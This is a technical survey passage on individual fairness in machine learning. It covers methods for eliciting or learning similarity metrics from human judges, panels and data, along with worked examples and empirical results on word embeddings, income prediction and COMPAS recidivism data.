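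Without such assumptions, a small sample can't guarantee fairness to every pair. Suppose the panel judges 5,000 of the 499,500 pairs. Any of the remaining 494,500 pairs could be at distance 0, so to be certain of treating them fairly, a lender would have to give both members of each pair the same odds. Because chains of unjudged pairs connect them, practically all 1,000 people would end up with the same odds. Ilvento avoids this by assuming the triangle inequality, and Olson and colleagues by assuming a single matrix.

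Kim and colleagues instead replace the guarantee for each pair with guarantees about averages. They choose a collection of comparison sets, each consisting of many pairs of people. For every set S in the collection, they require that

average of |h(x) − h(y)| over S ≤ average of d(x, y) over S, plus a small slack τ.

They call this metric multifairness. How much it protects people depends on the collection. Suppose 80% of group P and 40% of group Q have good credit, and the metric assigns a distance of 0.6 to two people with different credit and 0 to two people with the same credit. A random member of P and a random member of Q have different credit 56% of the time, so their average distance is 0.336. A lender could then give everyone in P a 70% chance of a loan and everyone in Q a 40% chance, because the gap of 0.3 is below the average distance. People in P with poor credit would be more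 likely to get a loan than people in Q with good credit.

Adding a comparison between members of P with good credit and members of Q with good credit prevents this. The average distance in that set is 0 and the gap in treatment is 0.3, so the lender violates the condition. Kim and colleagues therefore want a very large collection of overlapping sets, such as all those that a short decision tree can pick out. The guarantee covers only groups that a simple computation can identify, which is why the approach is called "computationally-bounded awareness".

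The number of judged pairs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparison sets, so a large collection doesn't require many more judgments. Suppose the lender has 50 yes-or-no features. Groups defined by one answer, such as all homeowners, give 5,050 comparisons, including those within a group. Groups defined by two answers give about 12 million, but the logarithm doesn't quite double. The number of judgments also rises as the smallest comparison set becomes rarer in the sample, so the panel may have to judge extra pairs from small groups. Kim and colleagues prove that any method using substantially fewer judgments makes nearly useless predictions.

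If people in a comparison set are close together, limiting the average gap in treatment also protects most individual pairs. For example, if the average distance is 0.01 and τ is 0.01, the average gap is at most 0.02. At least 90% of the pairs must then have a gap of no more than 0.2. The remaining pairs have no such protection, and neither do small groups that don't fit any simple description. Rothblum and Yona's standard covers every sufficiently large group, but enforcing it requires the full metric.

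One practical advantage is that an organisation can enforce the condition on a model it did not build. For example, an advertising platform could let advertisers say whom they want to reach, then adjust the probabilities before showing any advertisements. The platform would need the panel's distances but not the data used to build the advertisers' models. Kim and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and leave tests of the method's performance to future work.

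### A judge who flags unfair pairs

Kim and colleagues' method still requires a panel to produce numerical distances, which Ilvento considers very hard for people. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018), a judge who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but can't state a metric only has to react to decisions. Each day, a few applicants arrive, the algorithm sets each one's odds of being selected, and the judge flags every pair whose odds differ by more than the distance between the two applicants, without saying by how much.

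Gillen and colleagues assume that the judge's flags follow a Mahalanobis distance, so each flag narrows down the matrices that could define it. Suppose the algorithm estimates that two applicants are 0.4 apart and gives them chances of 70% and 30%. If the judge flags the pair, the estimate was too high. If he doesn't, they are at least 0.4 apart. If the algorithm had instead given them chances of 50% and 40%, the lack of a flag wouldn't have shown whether 0.4 was too high. In such cases the algorithm leaves its estimate unchanged.

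The algorithm may never learn some distances accurately, but they matter only if they limit its decisions. Gillen and colleagues prove that the number of pairs it treats unfairly by more than ε is at most a constant times

k²m² log(m/ε),

where k is the number of applicants per day and m is the number of features. This limit doesn't depend on how long the algorithm runs, so serious violations must eventually stop. It holds for any sequence of applicants, even one chosen to cause trouble.

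The limit can still be very high. With ten applicants a day, 20 features and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives about 300,000, before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant. Ten applicants form 45 pairs a day, so 300,000 pairs would take more than 18 years to arrive. The algorithm may do much better on ordinary data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Gillen and colleagues measure the cost to the lender as regret, the difference between what the algorithm earns and what the best fair policy would have earned with full knowledge from the start. Regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of days, so the average regret per day shrinks towards zero. They compare the algorithm with the best fair policy because the judge's idea of fairness may conflict with profit. A college, for example, might want to favour disadvantaged applicants even if it expects them to get lower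 grades.

The guarantee covers only people who apply on the same day. Two identical applicants can get different odds if one applies on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and someone who applies alone has no protection. Gillen and colleagues defend this limit partly by arguing that an algorithm shouldn't have to repeat choices it made before it knew anything about the metric. They also say that no algorithm can keep both regret and violations low if the condition applies across days.

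### Judges who follow no metric

Gillen and colleagues asked whether their results would hold if the judge missed some violations or didn't follow a Mahalanobis distance. Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, show that much of the guarantee would still hold. Their judge needs to flag only one unfair pair on each day that has any. The judge's distances must be symmetric and nonnegative, but they may violate the triangle inequality and change from day to day.

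Their algorithm turns each flag into invented training examples. Suppose the judge objects that one applicant had an 80% chance of a loan and another only 30%. With ten applicants a day and a margin of 0.1, the algorithm adds 110 copies of the first applicant labelled "refuse" and 110 copies of the second labelled "approve". The expected number of errors on these copies is

110 × (1 + first applicant's chance − second applicant's chance),

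so the algorithm can reduce it by lowering the first chance or raising the second. An ordinary learning algorithm that aims only for accuracy then also learns to avoid gaps like the one the judge flagged. The number of errors keeps falling even after the second applicant overtakes the first, so the judge may later have to flag the pair in the other direction.

Both the regret and the number of days with a violation now grow at most with the square root of the number of days. Violations become rarer but can continue indefinitely, whereas they must eventually stop under Gillen and colleagues' stronger assumption. If the algorithm chooses among 1,000 candidate rules in the example above, the limit on days with a violation is about 315 times the square root of the number of days. For about the first 100,000 days, this limit would allow a violation every day, and after 10 million days it still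 allows violations on about 10% of them. A human judge couldn't review that many batches, though a computer system could process them quickly.

The limit on violations also depends on an extra assumption, which Bechavod and colleagues added in January 2022 after finding an error in their original proof. The algorithm minimises a combined penalty for inaccuracy and unfairness. If it were much more accurate than any fair policy on days without violations, those gains could offset the penalty for violations on other days. The corrected result assumes that this doesn't happen. Bechavod and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable if the judge's view of fairness fits the prediction task, or if each day's applicants resemble those of other days.

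If applicants come at random from a fixed population, averaging the policies from all the days gives a guarantee like Rothblum and Yona's. Ignoring constants, both the share of violating pairs and the extra slack are at most one divided by the fourth root of the number of days. Getting both down to 1% would take about 100 million days of batches. The five people in the earlier example would have no more protection than before. In 2019, Jung and colleagues instead asked judges directly which pairs deserved similar treatment.

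### Panels and missing outcomes

The algorithm of Bechavod and colleagues receives feedback on the accuracy of every decision, but a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. If early records mistakenly lead the lender to refuse everyone from one district, it will never see those people repay, and the mistake can last indefinitely. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) adapts the method to this situation using algorithms for bandit problems, in which a learner sees the results only of the options it tries and so must balance trying uncertain options against choosing those that already look good.

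They also replace the single judge with a panel that can change from day to day. A parameter, also called γ but unrelated to Rothblum and Yona's slack, sets the share of members who must object before a pair counts as a violation. Suppose two applicants' chances differ by 0.3, and the five panel members would accept differences of at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.5. Three of the five object, so the pair is a violation if γ is 0.6 or lower but not if it is 0.8. If γ is 0.2, one objection is enough, which has the same effect as Ilvento's suggestion of using the smallest distance that any arbiter gives. The members' task doesn't depend on γ, so the lender can reuse their answers to see how different values affect accuracy.

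*Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) extends this to any rule for combining judgments that is monotone, meaning that an additional objection can never turn a violation into acceptable treatment. An organisation could, for example, count a violation only when both a lawyer and a community representative object.

Bechavod and Roth expect a well-chosen panel to reduce the effect of individual biases, but it won't correct a bias that most of its members share. *Non-Comparative Fairness for Human-Auditing and Its Relation to Traditional Fairness Notions* (2021) objects that most research on fairness assumes unbiased auditors. It proposes testing auditors by comparing their judgments with those of a system or a trained expert whose biases are already known. But measuring the expert's biases already requires a standard of fairness.

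### Acting before the standard is settled

*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) returns to an explicit standard but doesn't require a complete metric. A panel's judgments determine which pairs of people deserve protection and how large a gap in scores is acceptable for each pair. An algorithm then changes the existing scores as little as possible to meet these limits. For example, if two people score 0 and 0.4 and the largest acceptable gap is 0.1, the algorithm changes their scores to 0.15 and 0.25.

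Shah also calculates what is lost by acting while two or more standards are still possible. Suppose four people score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. One possible standard allows a gap of at most 0.1 between the first two people and between the last two. The other applies the same limit only to the middle two.

| Standard | Scores after the change | Largest change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First and last pairs | 0.25, 0.35, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.05 |
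| Middle pair | 0.20, 0.45, 0.55, 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Both, to be safe | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.15 |

Satisfying both standards requires three times as much change as satisfying either one alone, and it removes half of the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Shah proves that this factor can reach n − 1 with n people, but that it cannot exceed a fixed limit if every acceptable gap is at least some minimum size. In cases like this one, asking a limited number of further questions about who is similar can show which standard applies and avoid most of the extra change.

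The standard covers only the pairs that somebody chose in advance to compare. Shah points out that if each of these pairs lies within a single community, a system can give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1 and still meet the standard.

### What outsiders can inspect

Dwork and colleagues wanted a public metric that people could discuss and improve. The methods in this section leave very different amounts of information for an applicant, a regulator or another lender to examine:

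| Method | What people provide | What an outsider could check, if published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rothblum and Yona | The whole metric | Any pair |
| Kim and colleagues | Numerical distances for a sample of pairs | Average treatment in each comparison set |
| Gillen and colleagues | Flags on all unfair pairs each day | Estimated distances, some of them inaccurate |
| Bechavod and colleagues | At most one flagged pair a day | The flagged pairs |
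| Bechavod and Roth | At most one pair a day flagged by a panel | The flagged pairs and the share of objections required |
| Shah | Protected pairs and acceptable gaps | Every protected pair |

A list of flags is a poor substitute for a metric. If the judge flags two applicants whose chances differ by 0.5, we learn only that their distance is less than 0.5. If he doesn't flag a pair, they may be far apart, or the algorithm may have treated them alike. The judge in Bechavod and colleagues' method can also change his standard every day, so an old flag may no longer reflect his view.

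An applicant who thinks the lender should have compared her with a successful applicant therefore can't calculate the distance between them and show that the difference in treatment was too large. She would have to persuade the judge to look at the pair, and if they applied on different days, the guarantee doesn't cover them anyway. A second lender can't adopt the first one's standard without hiring the same judge. The first lender also has a problem if it replaces its classifier, because the judge's flags were responses to the old one's decisions. Ilvento's method takes more work at the start but produces a metric that several lenders can use and critics can examine.

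Bechavod and colleagues have a good reason to accept these losses. If a judge's views don't fit any metric, publishing one would mislead outsiders about the judge's standard. Their approach best suits a company that wants to check its own decisions continually. It is a weaker basis for regulation, because a regulator must be able to tell companies in advance which differences in treatment it will accept.

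## Learning the metric from data

The methods described so far need a person to answer questions about applicants or review decisions about them. Many lenders have no such person but do have many records of past applicants. Olson and colleagues call learning a similarity metric from observed data alone an ill-posed problem, because the data don't determine a single answer. For example, the records of Ana, Ben and Carla give their test scores and hours of coaching, but they don't show whether coaching should count. The methods in this section all add something to the records, such as a list of cases that someone considers alike, and this addition supplies the judgment of who is similar.

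### Ignoring the ways in which comparable cases differ

*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes two methods, FACE and EXPLORE. FACE starts with a group of people whom someone has declared comparable. It finds the main ways they differ, then ignores differences of that kind when comparing any two people.

Suppose a college's admissions staff consider four applicants equally able. Their test scores are 60, 69, 71 and 80, and they had 0, 11, 9 and 20 hours of coaching. If we plot their differences from the group's average, in tens of test points and tens of hours, the applicants lie at (−1, −1), (−0.1, 0.1), (0.1, −0.1) and (1, 1). The diagonal on which ten extra points go with ten extra hours accounts for 4 of the total squared variation of 4.04, or 99%.

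FACE takes this diagonal as the sensitive subspace, the set of directions along which differences don't count. When there are hundreds of features, it finds the main directions by singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them.

To remove the diagonal from a difference (Δ₁, Δ₂) between two people, we subtract the average of Δ₁ and Δ₂ from each of them. The length of what remains is the new distance:

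d(x, y) = |Δ₁ − Δ₂| / √2.

This is a Mahalanobis distance with m₁₁ = m₂₂ = ½ and m₁₂ = −½. For the three earlier applicants, it gives these results:

| Pair | Difference | After removing the diagonal | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana and Ben | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Ana and Carla | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 |
| Ben and Carla | (0, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 |

Ana and Ben are now alike, and Carla differs from both. Apart from the scale, this is the metric we earlier gave to someone who believes that ten hours of coaching raise a score by about ten points. Nobody had to state that belief here because it was implicit in the choice of the four applicants. If the staff had instead picked four applicants with equal scores and different amounts of coaching, FACE would have ignored coaching and made Ben and Carla alike.

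The user also has to decide how many directions to remove. If the data has only two features, removing two directions would put everyone at distance 0 from each other. The remaining directions count equally, in whatever units the data is recorded in, so FACE learns which directions to ignore but not how much weight to give the others.

### Learning from pairs

EXPLORE uses pairs of cases, some with the label "comparable" and others with the label "incomparable". It assumes that the chance of a pair being comparable depends on its Mahalanobis distance d:

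P(comparable) = 2 / (1 + exp(d²)).

A pair at distance 0 is certain to be comparable, but the probability falls to 54% at distance 1 and 4% at distance 2. EXPLORE looks for the matrix that makes the actual labels most likely, much as Olson and colleagues do with triplet queries. It uses the incomparable pairs to learn which differences should count, and the formula that converts distance to probability sets the scale of the distances.

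Mukherjee and colleagues point out that both methods are probabilistic and therefore tolerate inconsistencies in the data. A few careless labels among thousands will not change the matrix much, but consistent errors will, just as they do with triplet queries.

The labels can come from a panel or from a rule applied to existing records. A rule requires no human effort per pair, but it then determines who counts as alike.

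### Tests on word associations

Mukherjee and colleagues first tried the methods on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes for each word from its use in text. Words with similar uses get similar lists, so embeddings also pick up prejudices. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published a test for this in 2017. It can compare flower names with insect names, for example, by how much closer each name is to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. The effect size is the gap between the two sets on this measure, divided by the standard deviation across all the names. Shuffling the names between the sets shows how often chance alone would produce a larger gap.

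For FACE, Mukherjee and colleagues treated 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as comparable, reasoning that a program screening résumés should treat all names alike. For EXPLORE, they used 50,000 pairs of names as comparable examples and 50,000 pairs of a positive and a negative word as incomparable examples. Some of the effect sizes follow. A dagger marks associations that remained statistically significant at the 5% level.

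| Association | Original | EXPLORE | FACE, 3 directions | FACE, 50 directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers or insects, pleasantness | 1.58† | 1.41† | 1.59† | 1.27† |
| Instruments or weapons, pleasantness | 1.46† | 1.44† | 1.48† | 1.49† |
| White or Black Americans' names, pleasantness | 1.36† | 0.62† | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Men's or women's names, career or family | 1.69† | 0.25 | 1.24† | 0.53 |
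| Maths or arts, male or female words | 1.50† | 1.34† | 1.35† | 1.16† |
| Science or arts, male or female words | 1.05† | 0.65 | 0.72† | 0.30 |
| Young or old people's names, pleasantness | 1.00† | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.16† |

Both EXPLORE and FACE with 50 directions made five of the seven unwanted associations statistically insignificant and kept all three harmless ones that the experiment included as a check. Two earlier methods of cleaning embeddings left all seven significant.

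A statistically insignificant association can still be present. Under EXPLORE, the association between science and male words still has an effect size of 0.65. Five of the seven unwanted associations concern people's names, which both methods learned from. Of the other two, each method made the one about science insignificant but not the one about maths. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that adding comparable gender-related words to the training data could help with maths. Removing more directions isn't always better. FACE halved the association with age when it removed three directions, but when it removed 50, the association was stronger than in the original embeddings.

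### Searching for the worst nearby case

A lender that has a metric must still train a classifier that respects it. The linear program of Dwork and colleagues covers only the people included in the program. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) presents SenSR, a method that instead searches for unfair treatment during training.

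They modelled it on correspondence studies, in which researchers send out nearly identical applications. In the best-known one, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with African-American names. SenSR automates the search for such revealing changes. For each person x in the training data with recorded outcome y, it looks for the altered version x′ that maximises

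error of the classifier on (x′, y) − λ d(x, x′)².

The second term penalizes large changes, except those within the sensitive subspace. The algorithm adjusts λ to keep the average squared distance below a small limit. SenSR then trains the classifier on the altered versions and repeats the search.

Suppose a classifier gives applicants a chance of admission equal to their score, so Ana has a 70% chance. Her file shows that she should be admitted, so the classifier's error on her is 0.3. Under the FACE metric above, a version of Ana with a score of 60 and no coaching is at distance 0 from her. The classifier gives this version a 60% chance, so its error rises to 0.4. SenSR therefore trains on the altered version, still with the outcome "admit", which pushes the classifier to take coaching into account.

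A version of Ana with a score of 80 and 20 hours of coaching is also at distance 0, and would get an 80% chance. SenSR ignores this version because the classifier's error on it is smaller. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, compare the classifier's outputs directly, so a gap of 10 percentage points counts in either direction. Their training method minimises

average error + ρ × average gap between each person and the worst nearby version,

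where ρ sets how much fairness matters relative to accuracy. The second term is closer to the Lipschitz condition and, like it, allows the same odds for everyone. SenSR avoids this by demanding accuracy on the altered versions, but the user then can't adjust fairness and accuracy separately.

Both methods control averages. If SenSeI's average gap is at most 0.02, Yurochkin and Sun's result guarantees that at most 10% of people have a nearby version whose treatment differs by 0.2 or more, but this doesn't protect any particular person. Yurochkin and colleagues acknowledge that their audit detects only violations that show up in the aggregate.

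### Results for names and incomes

Yurochkin and colleagues tested SenSR on a neural network that classifies words as positive or negative. People's names should have no effect on the classification, so the metric puts all names at distance 0 from one another. The researchers learned the sensitive subspace from about 11,000 baby names, only 32 of which were among the 94 names in the test. In another version, SenSR-E, they learned it from the 94 test names. They also tried projection, which removes the sensitive subspace from the data before ordinary training.

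The table gives the average gaps in the network's scores between white and Black Americans' names and between men's and women's names. The last column compares two sentences without names, one suggesting going out for Italian food and the other for Mexican food.

| Method | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
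| Projection | 94% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| SenSR | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR-E | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

SenSR nearly eliminated the gaps with little loss of accuracy. SenSR-E did even better on the names it had learned from, but its cuisine gap was almost five times as large as SenSR's. Yurochkin and colleagues call this "fairness over-fitting". They warn that a sensitive subspace based on very specific expert knowledge may not generalise. They checked this with only a single pair of sentences, and they want datasets and procedures for checking it.

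They also used the Adult dataset, which contains records of about 45,000 people, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They built the sensitive subspace from the gender and race columns and the direction given by the weights of a logistic regression trained to predict gender from the other features. This choice assumes that anything that helps a weighted sum predict gender shouldn't count when comparing people.

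Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with a metric from EXPLORE. They labeled two people comparable if they were of opposite gender and on the same side of the $50,000 line, and incomparable if they were on different sides. They then removed the gender-predicting direction from the learned matrix.

Both teams measured individual fairness by swapping "husband" and "wife" in each record, or by changing gender and race, and counting how often the prediction stayed the same. The gender gap in the table is a group measure. It compares the classifier's accuracy for men and for women, separately among high and low earners, and combines the two differences as a root mean square. Balanced accuracy gives high and low earners equal weight because only a quarter of the people are high earners.

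| Method | Balanced accuracy | Same for husband and wife | Same for any gender and race | Gender gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 0.179 |
| Projection | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 0.145 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 0.082 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 0.068 |
| SenSR with EXPLORE, using gender | 79.4% | 96.6% | 98.7% | 0.065 |
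| SenSR with EXPLORE, without gender | 78.9% | 93.3% | 99.3% | 0.066 |

Adversarial debiasing, a method aimed at group fairness, halved the gender gap but made individual treatment less consistent than ordinary training did. With SenSR, changing "husband" to "wife" altered about 7% of predictions instead of 15%, but balanced accuracy fell by four percentage points. EXPLORE did slightly better than the gender-regression metric when the classifier used gender, and about as well when it didn't. Mukherjee and colleagues prefer to leave gender out despite the lower husband-and-wife figure, because they think it is too likely to bias income predictions.

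Yurochkin and Sun tested SenSeI, the method that Olson and colleagues used in 2026, on predicting incomes and occupations and on detecting toxic comments. They reported that it did better on fairness measures than several other methods, including SenSR.

### Changing the data instead of the distance

As Olson and colleagues note, learning a Mahalanobis distance amounts to moving people to new positions and then measuring ordinary distances between them. In the coaching example, we could replace each applicant's two features with one number, the score minus the hours of coaching, and get the same metric up to scale. Computer scientists call these new positions a representation. A firm that trains on the representation never handles the original features, so it can use any learning method.

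Zemel, Wu and colleagues introduced this approach to fairness in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013). They describe each person as a mix of a few typical profiles. An algorithm chooses the profiles, aiming to preserve the original data, predict past outcomes and give both groups the same average mix. If a strong profile makes up 30% of one group's average mix, it should also make up 30% of the other's. No one labels pairs of people as alike or different. Who counts as alike depends instead on the requirement of equal mixes and on the past outcomes. The requirement is the "we're all equal" assumption of Friedler and colleagues, and the past outcomes influence which differences between people are preserved.

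Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019) dropped the demand for equal mixes in *iFair*. Their algorithm deletes the protected attributes, measures distances on the remaining features, and looks for a representation that preserves those distances while staying close to the original data. The judgment lies in choosing which attributes to protect, because iFair treats every other recorded difference as genuine, an assumption something like "what you see is what you get". If two equally creditworthy applicants of different races live in different ZIP codes, iFair tries to preserve the distance created by their addresses.

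*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, a later paper by the three researchers that same year, added a graph whose links join people who deserve similar outcomes. The algorithm keeps people close to their nearest neighbours in the data and also pulls linked people together. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), which concerns a risk score used in American courts, classifies this as a way to use human judgments without learning an explicit metric.

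The links can also be made without a panel. If a college can't compare scores across two kinds of school, it can rank applicants within each kind and link those at the same rank. A student in the top 10% at a poorly funded school then counts as similar to one in the top 10% at a well-funded school, even if their scores differ by 200 points. This takes very little work, but it assumes that the two groups have the same distribution of ability.

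### Spreading a few known similarities through a network

*FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) extends the use of partial information to networks, such as the users of a social media site and their connections. Earlier methods for networks assumed that someone had already specified the similarity of every pair, which takes a lot of work for large networks. FairExpand starts from a limited number of pairs whose similarity is known and alternates between two steps.

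First, it trains a neural network on the task, with a penalty that grows when similar people get different outputs. For each pair whose similarity is known, the penalty is that similarity times the squared distance between their outputs. For example, if two users have a similarity of 1 and outputs of 0.8 and 0.3, the pair adds 0.25 to the penalty.

Then a second model uses the first network's outputs to predict which other pairs are similar. It treats known pairs as positive examples and all others as unlabelled, because nobody has checked whether most of them are similar. The pairs with the highest predicted probability are added to the list. When few pairs are known, the model tends to select only people who already appear in a known pair and gives all other pairs an uninformative probability of 0.5. To reach the rest of the network, FairExpand also adds some pairs at random. If it adds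 100 pairs per round with a random share of 10%, it takes the 90 most likely pairs and 10 at random. Both steps then repeat with the longer list.

Salganik and colleagues tested the method by classifying the members of six real networks. They report that it consistently improved individual fairness while maintaining high accuracy. They measured fairness against the full set of similarities, including those hidden during training, so the improvement extends beyond the pairs the algorithm started with.

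FairExpand starts from pairs of people already judged to be similar, and Salganik and colleagues deliberately leave open where those judgments come from. Their experiments therefore show that the method can extend a given standard of similarity, but not that the standard is a good one. The method could also spread mistakes, because training pulls the outputs of supposedly similar people together, and the second model then uses those outputs to find more similar people. If the original pairs all come from one community, the method may apply that community's idea of similarity to everyone else.

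### Bias in the data and the proxies

All these methods can learn the bias that the metric is supposed to remove. In Mukherjee and colleagues' income experiment, for example, a man who earns $52,000 and a woman who earns $48,000 for the same work would fall on opposite sides of the income threshold. The rule can therefore label them incomparable, and EXPLORE learns to give weight to whatever else distinguishes them. Removing the gender-predicting direction afterwards corrects only the part of this bias that a weighted sum of the features can detect.

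A weighted sum of features sometimes can't detect group membership even when the features together determine it. Suppose half the members of group S have both of two yes-or-no features and half have neither, while everyone in group T has exactly one, split evenly between the two. Each feature is then equally common in both groups, so a logistic regression that predicts group membership gives both features zero weight. Removing the sensitive subspace therefore leaves both features unchanged, and a neural network trained on them can identify every person's group. FACE could remove both features if the comparable cases came from both groups, but it would also discard any legitimate information they contain.

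A linear method can also remove too much. If women in the data have worked fewer years on average, the direction that predicts gender includes years of experience. Removing that direction also shrinks the distance between a man with two years of experience and a man with twenty.

Bechavod and colleagues doubt for more general reasons that a person's sense of similarity would fit a simple formula such as the Mahalanobis distance. Mukherjee and colleagues' methods partly address this doubt because they can run on features that a neural network has already transformed, where a straight direction can correspond to a complicated pattern in the original records. The income results are also somewhat reassuring. SenSR made predictions more consistent when "husband" and "wife" were swapped, even though, as Yurochkin and colleagues point out, their sensitive subspace didn't directly include that difference.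 Projecting out the same subspace barely helped, which suggests that SenSR's search for nearby cases partly compensates for what the subspace leaves out.

Yurochkin and Sun respond to the worry about biased past decisions with an artificial example, in which they gave SenSeI the correct metric and training data where similar cases had different outcomes. As they increased ρ, the classifier eventually stopped reproducing the bias. Suppose a committee admitted 30 of 100 applicants like Ana and 70 of 100 like Ben, and the metric puts Ana and Ben at distance 0. With a high enough ρ, both kinds of applicant get about a 50% chance. This removes the gap, but the 50% still comes from the committee's past decisions. If the committee was right about applicants like Ben and wrong about those like Ana, both kinds should have had a 70% chance.

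The reply also assumes that the metric is correct, and collecting more data won't necessarily make it so. In Yurochkin and colleagues' guarantee for SenSR, the error terms due to a limited sample shrink as the number of training examples grows, but the term due to errors in the metric doesn't depend on that number. They note that this term disappears if the learned matrix approaches the true one as the data accumulate. If the comparable cases reflect a consistent prejudice, the learned matrix will approach the wrong matrix, and the error will remain.

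## What people say when asked who is similar

Ilvento's proofs assume arbiters who answer consistently and agree with one another, and Olson and colleagues tested their method on computer-generated answers. Other researchers have questioned real people, mostly about predicting reoffending. Many used data on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of committing another crime and helps American judges decide whom to release on bail. The news organisation ProPublica gathered these data, which cover 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They include each defendant's age, sex, race and criminal history, the program's risk score from 1 to 10, and whether police arrested the person again within two years. A new arrest stands in for a new crime, so the data miss any crime that led to no arrest.

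### Similarity inferred from risk ratings

In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), Hanchen Wang and four colleagues tried to learn a metric from jurors' opinions. They recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the answers of the 20 who passed the attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. Each person judged the same 200 defendants, rating how likely each was to commit another crime within two years and saying whether to grant bail.

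Wang and colleagues inferred the similarity between defendants from the survey's 1-to-5 ratings rather than asking respondents about it directly. If a respondent rated defendant a at 2, b at 3 and c at 5, they took her to mean that a is more similar to b than to c. They did this because organisations often have records of past ratings but rarely have answers to triplet queries.

Three methods each learned a Mahalanobis distance from the ratings of 140 defendants. The first pulls defendants with the same rating together and keeps those with other ratings out of their neighbourhood, the second spreads out defendants with different ratings, and the third fits the inferred triplets. On the other 60 defendants, the learned metrics agreed with the inferred triplets clearly more often than straight-line distance did. The learned metrics were only slightly better than straight-line distance at predicting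 a defendant's rating from the five most similar defendants.

They also trained the triplet method on the COMPAS program's own scores and reported that it beat plain distance by a large margin, but their figures don't support this. Plain distance contradicted 40% of the triplets, and the learned metrics contradicted 38% or 39%. When c's score had to exceed b's by more than four points, plain distance contradicted 35% and the learned metrics 30% or 31%, a gap about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

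A risk rating is also a poor substitute for a judgment of similarity. A 19-year-old with one arrest and a 45-year-old with ten might both get a 4, and the method would treat them as alike even if the juror saw nothing in common between them. This is defensible if risk is all that matters, but then the metric mostly reproduces a risk prediction. The payments also pushed jurors toward predicting risk. Jurors earned ten cents for every bail decision that matched the later arrest data and lost ten cents for every one that didn't, so a juror who thought that police arrest some groups too readily could lose money by allowing for it.

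The respondents differed most over bail:

| Respondent's own rating of the defendant | Average share granted bail | Most lenient respondent | Strictest respondent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely unlikely to reoffend | 99.6% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Unlikely | 96.6% | 100% | 77.9% |
| Neither | 84.7% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 76.5% | 0% |

Jurors can disagree in this way even if they agree about who is similar. Two jurors could give all 200 defendants the same ratings, and so produce the same metric, while one released most of the high-risk defendants and the other released none. A metric learned from the ratings wouldn't settle their disagreement, because the Lipschitz condition doesn't determine how much risk should rule out release.

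### Asking who deserves equal treatment

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, asked about pairs directly. Given defendants A and B, a person can answer that the classifier should treat them the same, that it should treat A at least as well as B, that it should treat B at least as well as A, or that it may treat them in any way. A distance can't express the second and third answers, because it is the same in both directions.

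In one study, 43 undergraduates each saw 50 random pairs of COMPAS records, which included race, and said whether the two defendants in each pair should get equal predictions. The students didn't know who had gone on to reoffend, and the researchers gave them no guidance about fairness. A student who thought that police watch minorities too closely could therefore discount some of a Black defendant's record.

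Each answer of "equal" becomes a constraint on the classifier's probabilities h:

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ γ,

with the same slack γ for every pair. The algorithm then looks for the most accurate classifier that meets all of one student's constraints. It repeats two steps. In one it raises a penalty on each pair whose probabilities are too far apart, and in the other it finds the classifier with the lowest total of errors and penalties. The final classifier picks at random among those from all the rounds. In the study, 1,000 rounds were enough. The answers don't have to obey the triangle inequality or fit any metric.

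Without constraints, the best classifier was wrong about 32% of defendants. Some students' answers allowed much more equal treatment with only slightly more errors. For others, each step towards equal treatment increased errors about as much as mixing in random guesses, which are wrong 50% of the time. With γ at 0.3, the resulting error rates differed by nearly 8 percentage points even among students who set about 16 constraints each. Error was correlated with the number of constraints a student set (0.69). The correlation was weaker (0.49) when counting only pairs in which one defendant reoffended and the other didn't, although equal predictions for these pairs must be partly wrong.

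These losses of accuracy depend on the type of classifier as well as on the students. Fifty pairs involve at most 100 of the 5,829 defendants in the cleaned data. A classifier that could change its predictions for only those people would lose at most about 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. Jung and colleagues used linear rules, which apply the same weights to everyone, so a constraint on one pair can change the predictions for thousands of others. The 50% benchmark is also too pessimistic. Only 46% of the defendants reoffended, so predicting that nobody will reoffend satisfies every constraint and is wrong 46% of the time.

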